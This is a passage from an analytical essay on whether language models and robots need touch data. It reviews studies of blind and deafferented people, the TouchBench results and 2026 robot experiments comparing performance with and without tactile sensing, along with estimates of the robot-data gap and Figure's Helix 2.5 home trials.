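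The gaps in blind people's knowledge are also informative. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study of animal appearance by Kim and colleagues, from the neuroscientist Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University. Blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears larger than cows. People often mention an elephant's size but have little reason to compare a bear with a cow. Similarly, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of manufactured objects whose colour serves no function.

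If language models resemble blind people in this respect, they should do well on facts about touch that people have reason to mention, and worse on comparisons that seem too obvious or trivial to write down. The parallel is loose, since a model is trained on far more language than anyone hears in a lifetime, and that text may mention the bear and the cow.

People can also know a fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes another study, by Connolly and colleagues, in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables. But when the researchers asked them to sort the foods into groups, they did not use colour.

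### LeCun's object on the table

In an interview in early 2022, LeCun gave an example of something too obvious to write down. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves with it. LeCun said he believed no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn it.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, could answer such questions easily, as can current chatbots. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so its success alone would not refute a claim about learning from text, but text-only models get the answer right too.

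LeCun may have been right that nobody had explained the point in writing, but he was wrong to conclude that no text implied it. As with Bender and Koller's question about the bear, the answer follows from things people write for other reasons, such as accounts of cups on trays, luggage on trains and the trick of pulling a tablecloth out from under the plates.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested GPT-2 with questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds more, and took its failures as proof that learning from text was not enough. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* reports that a later version of GPT-3 did much better on the same questions, word for word. It also describes trying similar questions to check that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand.

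A question that today's models get wrong is therefore poor evidence of a hard limit. A stronger case needs a reason why no amount of the available kinds of data could imply the answer. LeCun had no such reason for the table, but there is one for the greasy glass, because no book or web page records how slippery that particular glass is today.

### Properties that a camera cannot see

*TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this kind of missing information. Five people wearing a head camera and a touch-sensing glove handled everyday objects, and the researchers cut the recordings into 900 clips. Most questions are comparisons between two clips, such as which bottle holds more liquid or which pillow is softer. Sometimes the camera shows the answer, as with a transparent bottle, but in other clips the bottle is opaque or the hand covers the relevant surface.

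The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two small open models on still frames from the clips. The models averaged 66.4% on 543 comparisons with a visible answer and 49.8% on 2,637 comparisons with a hidden answer, where guessing would give 50%. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at properties that appeared in both groups. On the hidden comparisons, three of the four models chose the second clip more than 70% of the time, whatever it showed.

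These scores are weak evidence of how well the models understand bottles, since a person watching a silent film of two opaque bottles might do no better. Zeng and colleagues also added the glove's readings to the prompt as 34 numbers with plain labels, such as peak force and contact area. With no further training, the models' average on the hidden comparisons rose to 62.9%, and to 68.7% when they received the numbers without the video. The models could already make some sense of touch readings, presumably because of what they had learned from text, but they had lacked the readings for the particular objects. This weakens the assumption that a model needs an internet-scale archive of touch data before it can use touch at all.

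Some of the hidden properties also left visible traces. Zeng and colleagues trained one of the small models on clips from four participants and tested it on clips from the fifth. It scored 67.4% on comparisons of hidden properties with video alone and 73.1% with touch added. The researchers suspect it learned indirect visual cues, such as the thickness of a stretched bundle of rubber bands. When the objects were new too, touch added 4.2 percentage points, but only 1.7 if each property counts equally. These are small differences for a test with five participants and one type of glove. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they might have scored higher if they could have reasoned before answering.

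Older models scored poorly on another touch test. *Touch-R1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o averaged 28.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 29.5% on a benchmark covering properties such as hardness, elasticity and friction. Friction was among their weaker areas, at 18.7% and 21.0%. The format of the readings can greatly affect such scores. One of the open models in *TouchBench* scored 69.7% on the hidden comparisons when given the readings as labelled numbers, but 56.4% when given them as a picture.

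### Describing a sensation and controlling a hand

In 2024, LeCun used a different kind of example when he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that machines could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill a dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. A chatbot's answer cannot refute this claim, because the claim is about physical skill.

None of the tests above required a model to move anything. A model can know that people experience cups strongly through touch without knowing how hard a robot hand should squeeze a thin plastic one. Even in *TouchBench*, the numbers summarised a whole clip after it had ended, and the models used them mainly to compare clips. A robot hand gripping a cup has no second cup to compare it with. When a question was about a single clip, such as whether a ball was firm, the numbers raised the average on hidden properties only from 50.2% to 51.1%.

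Poor description doesn't rule out good control, either. A robot could learn a grip that no language model can describe, much as people have skills they can't put into words. Written laboratory benchmarks, like the tests above, measure only description.

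## Experiments that remove or add touch, in people and robots

Researchers can measure how much touch contributes to hand control by comparing how well a person or robot does a physical task with and without touch. Physiologists have done this with local anaesthetic, and have also tested people who lost their sense of touch to illness. In 2026, several robotics groups trained the same robots with and without touch readings.

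### Numbed fingertips

The film of a woman lighting a match, which Brooks cites, comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. With normal fingertips, she takes a match from its box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are numb, this takes her nearly half a minute. She tries several times to get a match out of the box, fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table, then takes another from the box and fumbles to turn it the right way round before lighting it. Throughout, she can see what she is doing and can still feel the rest of her hand and the pull of her muscles.

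The woman lighting two matches is only an illustration, but larger experiments support it. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites one in which 7 of 10 people dropped an object when their finger pads were numb, though nobody normally would. It also cites several studies in which people with numb fingers gripped too hard. Gripping hard is a reasonable precaution for someone who can't feel an object slip, if the object is sturdy enough to take it.

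*Properties of cutaneous mechanoreceptors in the human hand related to touch sensation* (1984) describes four types of touch receptor in the hand's hairless skin. Two respond mainly when pressure changes, and the other two keep responding while the pressure lasts. One of the first two, common in the fingertips, picks up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

These signals let people adjust their grip on a greasy glass without knowing that it is greasy. When someone lifts a small object between finger and thumb, the grip tightens in step with the load. The person squeezes harder if the surface is more slippery, but usually only slightly harder than needed to stop the object from sliding. Friction begins to influence the grip about 0.1 seconds after the fingers make contact. If the object later slips slightly, the grip tightens within 0.06 to 0.08 seconds, too fast for a deliberate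 decision, and the person then keeps the new setting from memory. People with numb fingertips lose this adjustment for friction.

Touch therefore matters most when the current grip turns out to be wrong. The rest of the time, people rely largely on a remembered grip setting. This fits Brooks's suggestion that people follow a plan and use touch to correct it.

### People who move by sight

Anaesthetic wears off before anyone can adapt to it, so it can't show how much ability people would recover with practice. A few people have lost both touch and proprioception permanently. The best known is Ian Waterman, whom papers call IW. A viral infection at the age of 19 left him without either sense below the neck, although his muscles still worked and he could feel pain and temperature. At first he couldn't control his movements. *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man* reports that he taught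 himself to do so over several years by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement.

The skill never became automatic. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that Waterman has to attend to every action, even sitting, and that a head cold can force him to bed because he can't concentrate well enough to move. Other patients have recovered less. *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements* reports that GL, a woman with a similar loss, never regained the ability to walk unaided. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes an earlier patient, GO, who could tap his fingers or trace shapes in the air while he watched his hands, but lost the ability after about 30 seconds without looking.

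Miall and colleagues asked Waterman, GL and a third person without touch, WL, to pick up 20 objects, including a pencil, a tennis ball, glass tubes and blocks of foam. Compared with six people of similar age, the three reached more slowly and opened their hands wider. They often stretched out the fingers they weren't using or folded them into the palm, perhaps because this kept them in view or left fewer joints to control. Their hand positions also varied more from one lift to the next, particularly with small objects.

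The three also rated the difficulty of 18 everyday tasks that healthy adults find easy. GL and WL rated the eight hardest as difficult or impossible, while Waterman rated only two as difficult. He said he does most of them in his own way and would find the normal way difficult or impossible. Losing these senses also slows fine work. One person with a severe loss took about 14 minutes to fit a set of grooved pegs into holes, around ten times as long as usual.

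These cases show that sight can replace much of touch, but doing so takes a lot of time and attention. They are an imperfect guide to robots. A robot without touch sensors is better off than Waterman in one way, because it still measures the angle of every joint, while he can't tell where his hand is unless he looks. But Waterman had 19 years of normal touch behind him, and already knew how heavy a full cup is and how easily an egg breaks. His recovery is evidence that a person can use a skill without touch, but weaker evidence that anyone could learn it without ever having felt anything.

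### Surgery without force feedback

Robotic surgery provides evidence from many more people. American regulators first cleared Intuitive's da Vinci system for general surgery in 2000. The surgeon sits at a console with a magnified view of the operation and moves two handles, and instruments inside the patient copy the movements. For more than two decades, the handles gave surgeons almost no sense of how hard the instruments were pulling, but surgeons performed millions of operations with them. They learned to judge force by eye, from how far tissue stretched, whether it turned pale, and how a thread tightened as they tied it.

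The da Vinci 5 surgical robot, cleared in 2024, can use instruments that measure the force on tissue and pass it back to the surgeon's hands. Its maker, Intuitive, reported that surgeons applied less force with these instruments in preclinical tests. Less force should mean less tissue damage, but preclinical tests can't show whether patients recover better.

The operations without force feedback show that video and instrument positions contain enough information for a large part of surgery, at least for a human brain. But many of these surgeons had also handled tissue directly, so, like Waterman, they could use what they had once felt to interpret what they saw.

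### How robots sense touch

Most touch-sensing robot fingertips use one of three methods. An optical sensor has a small camera inside the fingertip, pointed at the back of a soft gel. An object pressing on the gel dents it, and software converts the picture of the dent into a map of the contact. A magnetic sensor has a soft surface that shifts when something presses or drags on it, and detectors underneath measure the resulting change in a magnetic field. A piezoresistive sensor is made of a material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. Thin grids of this material fit into a fabric glove, so people can wear them during ordinary tasks.

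The three methods produce data in incompatible formats. In *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) used one robot hand whose optical fingertips each produce a map of 240 by 240 points, and another whose magnetic fingertips each have 120 points with three readings per point. Some of their fabric gloves have only 9 or 16 points per fingertip. Sensors also differ in how often they take readings and whether they measure sideways force. A network trained on one sensor's output can't use another's, so developers can't simply pool their recordings. Most of each recording is also blank, because most points on a hand are touching nothing at any given moment.

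Han and colleagues' model, LingBot-Touch, handles the mismatch by assigning each sensing point to its place on a standard fingertip and scaling every reading to a common range. The network trains on short clips with 80% of the points hidden, predicting a summary of what those points registered. The training data consists of 4,983 hours of recordings, two thirds from people wearing gloves and the rest from teleoperated robot hands.

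The researchers then tested whether data from one kind of sensor help with another. They added recordings from two kinds of sensor to a few hundred hours from a third, for a total of 1,000 hours. The added recordings improved seven of eight measures, such as how accurately the network estimated force. But 1,000 hours from the third kind alone did better than the mixture on seven of the eight, especially in locating the contact. Human touch recordings also seem to help robots. *TouchScale* (2026) found that training on 500 hours of human sight and touch recordings raised a robot's success on all four tasks tested.

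*FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach to the mismatch. It combined about 3,000 hours of data from 26 sources and 21 sensors. Each sensor has its own encoder, which sorts the readings by the part of the hand they come from, such as the thumb tip or the palm. A single shared network learns from the output of all the encoders. To use a new sensor, a developer has to train a new encoder but can keep the shared network.

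### Robots trained with and without touch

In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the cleanest comparisons. They trained a two-armed robot first on 22,889 hours of egocentric video without touch, then on 100 hours of teleoperated work with touch on more than 200 everyday objects, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each task. The model plans a short series of movements from camera images, and a second network uses touch readings to adjust the plan several times while the hand is moving.

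On 12 real tasks, with 16 trials of each, this robot averaged 65%, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The best competing model, which had no touch, averaged 35%, but it differed in other ways too. So the researchers also tested their own model without touch input on six of the tasks, and its average fell from 65% to 42%.

The table compares this result with others from 2026. In the rows for Han, Yuan and Yang, the figures without touch come from π0.5 or a version of it. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model made by Physical Intelligence.

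| Experiment | Tasks and trials | Without touch | With touch | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | 6 real tasks, 16 trials each | 42% | 65% | Nothing reported |
| Han and colleagues | 26 real tasks, 20 trials each | 48.1% | 69.9% | Only the added touch encoder and its connections |
| Yuan and colleagues | 5 real tasks, 20 trials each | 45.3% | 62.5% | About 3,000 hours of extra training data |
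| Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleTouch* | 4 real tasks, 20 trials each | 37.5% | 71.3% | An added network for touch |
| The same, in simulation | 4 tasks, 100 trials each | 39.0% | 74.3% | Nothing reported |

Gains of 17 to 35 percentage points are large, and they come from several groups using different hands, sensors and models. Han and colleagues also added their touch encoder to three other models. The average rose from 48.3% to 73.1% for one, from 45.4% to 68.6% for another, and from 21.6% to 35.6% for the third, a simpler model that learns only by imitating demonstrations.

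Adding touch carelessly can make a robot perform worse. When Niu and colleagues fed touch readings directly into π0.5, its average on the 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. Yuan and colleagues tried two ways of adding touch without first training the model on large amounts of touch data, and both did worse on the study's main real-world tasks than π0.5 did without touch. In Han and colleagues' experiments, raw readings lowered the score in 22 of 104 combinations of task and model. One model's success rate at moving an egg fell from 65% to 29%. With only 200 demonstrations of most tasks, a model has little chance to learn what thousands of mostly blank readings mean, and training on them may make it use the camera images less.

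These failures make negative results hard to interpret. When touch data doesn't help a robot, a forecaster needs to know how the developers put the data into the model before concluding that the task doesn't require touch.

### Adding touch to a model trained without it

Yang and colleagues tested whether a model has to learn touch from the start, alongside pictures and text. If it does, developers would have to repeat their most expensive training once they had enough touch data. They took π0.5, which had never received touch readings, attached a network to process them, and trained the combination on just 50 demonstrations per task. The added network had to predict the fingertips' touch readings over the next few moments as well as choose movements, which gave it more to learn from in each demonstration.

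The resulting model beat Yuan and colleagues' model, which had 3,000 hours of touch training, on all six simulated tasks and three of four real ones, and tied on the fourth. Its touch readings first passed through an encoder that other researchers had trained on touch data, so the experiment does not show that 50 demonstrations are enough by themselves. But when Yang and colleagues replaced this encoder with a general-purpose image encoder, the average on four simulated tasks fell only from 74.3% to 67.8%, still far above the 39.0% without touch.

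This probably works because the sensors have a camera behind a gel, so each touch reading is a picture. A network that can already process pictures can reuse some of that ability on pictures of dents in a gel. The specialised encoder mattered more on the most delicate job, inserting a tube, where success fell from 100% to 73% with the image encoder.

Touch data also seem to bring diminishing returns. Han and colleagues tested one model on five tasks, using touch encoders trained on different amounts of data. The model succeeded 55.9% of the time without touch, 69.8% with an encoder trained on 1,000 hours of data, and 81.4% with one trained on 4,000 hours. Another 1,000 hours added less than one percentage point. This encoder was small, though, and larger ones may keep improving with more data.

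For forecasts, this is evidence against the view that robots need as much touch data as chatbots needed text. A few thousand hours of data is a lot for a company to collect, but tiny compared with what is on the web. The experiments support this only for tasks that developers have demonstrated, because every robot in the table trained on dozens or hundreds of examples of its task before the test.

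Robots can also be slower than people to respond to touch. Yang and colleagues' model takes about 0.6 seconds on average to work out its next series of movements, roughly eight times as long as a person takes to tighten their grip on a slipping object. The model can use touch to judge whether a plug is lined up with its socket, but it is probably too slow to catch a sliding glass. Niu and colleagues try to address this delay with more frequent corrections. Removing those corrections lowered the average on their six tasks from 65% to 60%.

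### Dexterity without touch sensors

Robots have also performed difficult finger movements without any touch readings. In 2019, OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the fingers. The network received the positions of the fingertips and the cube and, for the main results, data from a modified cube on how its faces had turned. It was trained in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, while the simulator varied conditions such as friction and the size of the cube. The real hand succeeded on 60% of easier scrambles and 20% of the hardest ones.

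The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but in an earlier project, turning a block to a requested position, OpenAI left them unused because they were hard to simulate accurately. The cube is also relatively easy to handle because it is sturdy, always the same shape, and visible to several cameras. So the result shows that a robot can compensate for missing touch with an enormous amount of practice on one object. It gives little evidence about objects that break, or about jobs where so much practice is impractical.

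A simulated experiment by Han and colleagues shows the same trade-off more clearly. They trained a robot hand to spin a pen, in three runs with different random starting points. Without touch, success averaged 31.8% with a standard deviation of 55.1 points, which for three runs means that one reached about 95% and the other two scored zero. With LingBot-Touch, the average was 97.1%, and the runs were nearly identical. The hand could therefore learn the task without touch, but touch made learning much more reliable. Touch similarly makes lighting a match faster and more reliable for a person.

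Real robots without touch can do well on some jobs. In Han and colleagues' tests, one model separated stacked cups 95% of the time, and π0.5 twisted off a cap 79% of the time. Niu and colleagues' robot scored 76% at turning a page after they removed touch. Physical Intelligence has had a robot turn a key in a lock without fingertip sensors.

### Which tasks improved most

Han and colleagues found the largest gains at steps where a camera can't show whether something has happened, such as a zipper's slider engaging or an SD card coming loose. With touch, one model's success rate at closing a zipper rose from 11% to 55%, and another's at ejecting an SD card rose from 32% to 92%. These are the most striking cases, but averages across all four models fit the pattern, rising from 30% to 59% for ejecting the SD card and from 28% to 63% for turning a single page with the same hand.

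Touch also helps with insertion, since the hand usually hides the last few millimetres from view. In Yang and colleagues' simulated tests, success at fitting an object into a hole rose from 25% without touch to 85% with it. Steady pressure is also hard to maintain using cameras alone. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 sometimes failed to press evenly on a dish while wiping it, and adding touch raised success from 30% to 60%.

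Lifting gained much less. In simulation, Yuan and colleagues' model and π0.5 each lifted a bottle 97% of the time, and π0.5 lifted a can slightly more often (72% against 65%). As with the sturdy glass, a firm grip holds a bottle or can whatever the exact friction.

More surprisingly, touch also helped little with moving an egg. On the hand with magnetic sensors, it raised the average success rate of Han and colleagues' four models only from 55% to 60%. An egg is light, and its shell withstands a much harder squeeze than a robot needs to lift it, so the margin for error may be wider than it seems. Forecasters can't judge that margin by whether people consider an object fragile.

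Adding touch still leaves many tasks unreliable. In Yang and colleagues' real-world tests, the robot inserted a USB plug only 30% of the time. Niu and colleagues' robot scored 35% at screwing in a light bulb and 47% at opening a lock. Han and colleagues' simplest model never took the cap off a pen, with or without touch. Other problems must also be limiting these robots, such as too few demonstrations, clumsy hands or slow control. People find most of these tasks easy, so a forecaster who expects touch data alone to bring robots up to human performance will probably be too optimistic.

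### What the trials can establish

Twenty trials give only a rough estimate of a robot's success rate on a task, since a robot that succeeds half the time will often score anywhere between 30% and 70%. In Yang and colleagues' USB plug task, the robot succeeded six times (30%) with touch and twice (10%) without, a difference that could easily be luck. Their mahjong result is more convincing, because the robot succeeded in all 20 trials with touch and in 8 without.

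Averages over many tasks are more reliable. Each of Han and colleagues' averages comes from 520 trials, and chance variation in the trials alone would rarely shift the difference between two averages by more than about six points. They report gains of 14 to 25 points for the four models.

Chance during training and differences in set-up are harder to rule out. Two of the groups tested π0.5 without touch on the same simulated tube-insertion task. It succeeded 41% of the time for Yuan and colleagues and 34% for Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues' own model, which is built on π0.5, scored 64% with touch removed. Touch therefore appears to add 36 points on this task when their full model is compared with that version, but 66 points when it is compared with their π0.5 result.

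The researchers also chose their own tasks. Han and colleagues say they picked all 26 so that touch would matter, which makes sense for testing a touch encoder. But an average gain of 22 points on such tasks doesn't show what share of the work in a kitchen, a warehouse or a laboratory needs touch. Commercial interests could also influence the choice, since several of Yuan and colleagues work for Sharpa, which makes touch-sensing robot hands. What companies pay for in ordinary use, such as the force sensors on Amazon's warehouse robot Vulcan, is a better guide to demand.

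None of these experiments tests for a hard limit, because none kept training a robot without touch until it stopped improving. Yuan and colleagues came closest when they trained π0.5 further on the robot recordings they had used for their own model, without the touch readings. On the four simulated tasks other than lifting, its average rose from 31.5% to 44.0%, compared with 59.5% for the model with touch. Nearly half of the apparent benefit of touch therefore came from more robot data, and there was no evidence that the model without touch was reaching its limit.

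## How much robot data exists, and whether human video can replace it

Yuan and colleagues' result suggests that a robot may fail at a task simply because it has had too little practice. A forecaster needs to know how much robot data of any kind developers have before attributing the failure to missing touch data.

### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. The reasoning goes as follows:

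1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that developers use to train a large vision-language model.
2. A robot has to learn from video paired with the robot's own motion commands, and the web contains no such data in bulk.
3. The largest dataset of this kind holds about one year of recordings, which many operators and robots working in parallel produced in less than a year.
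4. At that rate, collecting as much data for robots as ChatGPT had for language would take 100,000 years.

The reading time is easy to check. If the training text contains 1.1 × 10^13 words, and a person reads 233 words a minute without ever stopping, the time is

1.1 × 10^13 / (233 × 60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 90,000 years.

LeCun's figure of 170,000 years, for a similar amount of text, is longer because his reader stops after eight hours a day.

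Goldberg accepts that models trained on enough data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and uses the calculation to ask when. The last step assumes that people keep collecting data at the 2025 rate, but they have already sped up. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported 270,000 hours of recordings, or 31 years, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. By April 2026 the company had more than 500,000 hours, according to *GEN-1* (2026), the announcement of its next model.

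The robot maker Figure is collecting faster still. Users of its Index app film themselves doing chores and other work, and upload about 35 minutes of video every second, according to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026). That is about 50,000 hours a day, or a plausible three hours a week for each of the app's 115,000 weekly users. At this rate, Figure would match Generalist's collection in ten days and reach 100,000 years of video in about 48 years, counting duplicates and poor footage.

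The table converts these figures to a common scale. It also includes *RDT2*, a robot model whose developers recorded people's demonstrations with a hand-held device.

| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset in Goldberg's comparison | About 9,000 | 1 | Video and robot movements |
| *RDT2* | Over 10,000 | Just over 1 | People using a hand-held device |
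| Ambi Robotics, early 2025 | About 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting parcels |
| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing recording devices |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | Over 500,000 | 57 | The same |
| Index, at its September 2026 rate | 18 million a year | 2,100 per calendar year | Video filmed by people at work |
| YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | 307 million | 35,000 | Video of every kind |
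| Text and images behind a large model | 876 million | 100,000 | Web data |

Much of the growth since 2025 doesn't meet Goldberg's definition of robot data. Generalist trains its base models without any robot recordings, and Index is video of people. Whether the gap is closing depends on how well this other data can substitute for robot data.

### What an hour of data is worth

Goldberg converts words into hours using human reading speed. If people read twice as fast, the gap would halve to 50,000 years, even though chatbots and robots would have learned no more than before.

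In an hour, a person can read about 14,000 words covering several subjects, while an hour of robot data may show one arm folding the same towel thirty times. Counting hours therefore understates the shortage, unless developers deliberately vary what they record. Every 1,000 hours of Index contain an average of 373 different tasks, 1,146 objects and 116 places, according to *Figure Officially Launches Index* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Generalist AI also found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the amount.

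However, nobody has shown that a robot needs as much movement data as chatbots had text. By LeCun's count, a four-year-old has been awake for only 16,000 hours. Generalist has over thirty times as many hours of data, yet describes its model as only beginning to master simple tasks, so a child must be learning much more from each hour.

Goldberg's comparison also leaves out that most vision-language-action models start from a network trained on web data. This should reduce the amount of robot data they need, though how much is unknown.

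Two of the strongest robot models of 2026, Generalist's GEN-1 and Figure's Helix 2.5, started with random weights and learned from recordings of people before any training on particular tasks. Generalist reports that GEN-1, after training on about an hour of robot data for each task, succeeded 99% of the time at servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor, GEN-0, averaged 64% on these tasks, and a version of GEN-0 trained without the recordings of people averaged 19%.

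The rise from 19% to 64% is the better measure of what the recordings contributed, because GEN-1 also had reinforcement learning and other improvements. All three jobs are repetitive, and Generalist says GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task. Still, 57 years of human recordings and an hour of robot practice were enough for reliable work on some tasks, so not every task can require 100,000 years of data.

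The amount of practice robots need for each new task may also keep falling. Generalist's GEN-1.5, released in August 2026, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration, without further training. IoT Tech News (2026) reports that the tasks were short and simple and that the success rates were modest.

### Where robot data comes from

Developers have four main ways to get more data, with very different costs. They also differ in whether they record force.

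Teleoperation produces data from the robot's own sensors and movements, but each hour of data takes at least an hour of an operator's time, plus a robot. Recording 100,000 years of data this way would be a huge project, though much more feasible than it sounds. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, wages alone would come to about $17.5 billion, and 10,000 robots running around the clock would need ten years.

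A teleoperated robot can record force if it has sensors in its joints, wrists or fingertips. But the operator usually can't feel those forces, so the recordings show how someone handles objects by sight. Generalist AI says that teleoperated movements are slower and less fluid because of this missing feedback, delays and poor visibility. More hours of such data would include plenty of force readings but few examples of skilled touch.

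**Simulation** replaces operators and robots with computing power. It works well for walking and balance. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the company trained a whole-body controller for its robot in more than 200,000 simulated environments and used it to replace 109,504 lines of hand-written code. But generating data can take a lot of computing. Nvidia made some of the training data for its robot model GR00T N1 with a family of video-generating models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these took about twenty times as much computation to train as GR00T N1 itself.

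A physics simulator calculates the force at every contact, so it can supply touch readings in any quantity, but their accuracy is a problem. Goldberg points out that friction depends on microscopic variations in a surface, and that soft materials deform in small but important ways. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. It is therefore hard to simulate the same hidden properties that make a greasy glass hard to judge from film.

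**Video of people** is the cheapest source when it already exists. YouTube's 35,000 years of video include a lot of cooking and laundry, but Goldberg thinks they don't record finger movements precisely enough to train robots. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing the camera position or having people wear motion sensors. According to Zhidongxi, Figure had paid $15 million to the people filming for Index by August 2026, when the collection held more than 16 million clips. That is a little under a dollar per clip, before processing costs.

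Ordinary video does not record force. A wearable or hand-held device can record it if fitted with sensors, as in the glove recordings used to train touch models, which run to a few thousand hours. People using these devices can also usually feel the object they are handling, which gives them an advantage over teleoperators. Even a device that records only position therefore captures movements guided by touch.

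**Working robots** can record data while doing work that customers pay for. Goldberg favours this approach and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which uses it. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about seven seconds per parcel. This shows that a company can fund a large dataset from ordinary business, though parcel sorting provides much less variety than thousands of people cooking and cleaning.

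These robots can log motor loads and readings from any force sensors they carry at little extra cost, and the forces they record are real. But a robot has to be good enough to sell before it can collect data this way. Goldberg proposes first making robots reliable at narrow jobs by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as calculating explicitly how an arm should move. Developers could then use the recordings to teach the robots related jobs, as Ambi did when it moved from sorting parcels to stacking them.

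### Figure's test in 30 unfamiliar homes

The strongest test of human video so far is Figure's trial of Helix 2.5, published on 17 September 2026. Figure first trained the model on Index, a collection of clips filmed from the worker's point of view in homes, warehouses, restaurants and factories. It then made a separate version for each of three household chores, using recorded examples of that chore. Finally, it rented 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where it had collected no data and tested each version 140 times.

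Figure ran the same trials with models that had the same design and the same training on each chore, but no training on Index. The counts below come from Figure's chart, as reproduced in *Helix 2.5, the Humanoid Model That Did Housework in 30 Homes It Had Never Seen* (Park, 2026).

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
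| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Both pillows and both sides of the duvet in place, with the duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports that the overall result rose from 9% to 56%. A robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and failed if a person had to step in for safety. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels without following a fixed layout. Figure also checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the chores. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to Tencent Technology's *Figure Rented 30 Homes to Test Its Robots on Housework*, so the model had not spent most of its training on them.

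The all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look larger than it would if each toy were scored separately. Suppose there are 14 toys and the robot has the same independent chance p of putting away each one, so its chance of finishing the room is p^14. A 40% success rate then means p is about 0.94, and a 5% success rate means p is about 0.81. On these assumptions, training on Index cut the failures per toy from 19% to 6%. This is still a large gain, but a sixfold rise in completed chores doesn't mean the robot became six times as skilful.

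The comparison also has a weak baseline. The models without Index started from random weights, whereas developers commonly start from a web-trained network. The test therefore shows that video of people is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than web data. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did start from a web-trained network, so it is a more useful comparison. Tencent Technology reports that Helix 2.5 achieved a similar success rate with half as much chore-specific data, even though Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it.

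Figure's robot completed 237 trials in homes it had never entered. Figure ran the test itself, but its chief executive, Brett Adcock, posted roughly four hours of footage. The robot had practised all three chores beforehand, so the test doesn't show whether it could do a new one. Some competitors were unimpressed, judging by GeekPark's *Figure AI Claims to Have Found a Scaling Law for Robots, but Peers Say It Doesn't Generalise at All* (2026). Their verdict is too strong if it means that the robot could work only in familiar rooms.

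The result is also weak evidence about touch. Like the sturdy glass, towels, duvets and most toys tolerate a wide range of grip forces. The harder problems were finding things, walking around furniture and getting both hands to the right place, and a camera records much of what matters for those. Figure's earlier *Project Go-Big* is similar in this respect, since its robot learned from human video alone to find its way through cluttered rooms, a task that involves little handling of objects.

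When it announced Helix 02, Figure said that fingertip touch sensors and palm cameras made more delicate work possible, such as picking out single pills and dispensing precise volumes from a syringe. The company didn't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the cameras, but it evidently doesn't treat human video as a complete substitute for sensing at the hand.

### Prediction error and task success

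Several companies have reported that robots improve predictably with more data, as language models do. Most of these results measure prediction error, which is how far a model's predicted next movement is from the one in a recording. Prediction error is easy to measure because it doesn't require running a robot, but task success is much more useful for forecasting what robots can do.

Generalist AI fitted the following formula to GEN-0's prediction error:

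L(D) = (D_c / D)^α.

Here L is the error on a particular set of tasks, D is the number of recorded movement sequences in the initial training data, and D_c and α are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion, multiplying it by 2^(−α). If α were 0.1, for example, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data, even though the curve is smooth.

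Generalist also tested whether models that made better predictions performed better on real robots. In blind comparisons, models with more initial training had higher average success rates after training on just 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, which reached 99% success in some cases, used the full initial dataset and more than 550 hours of task-specific data. So large amounts of general data improved success, but the models still needed task-specific training.

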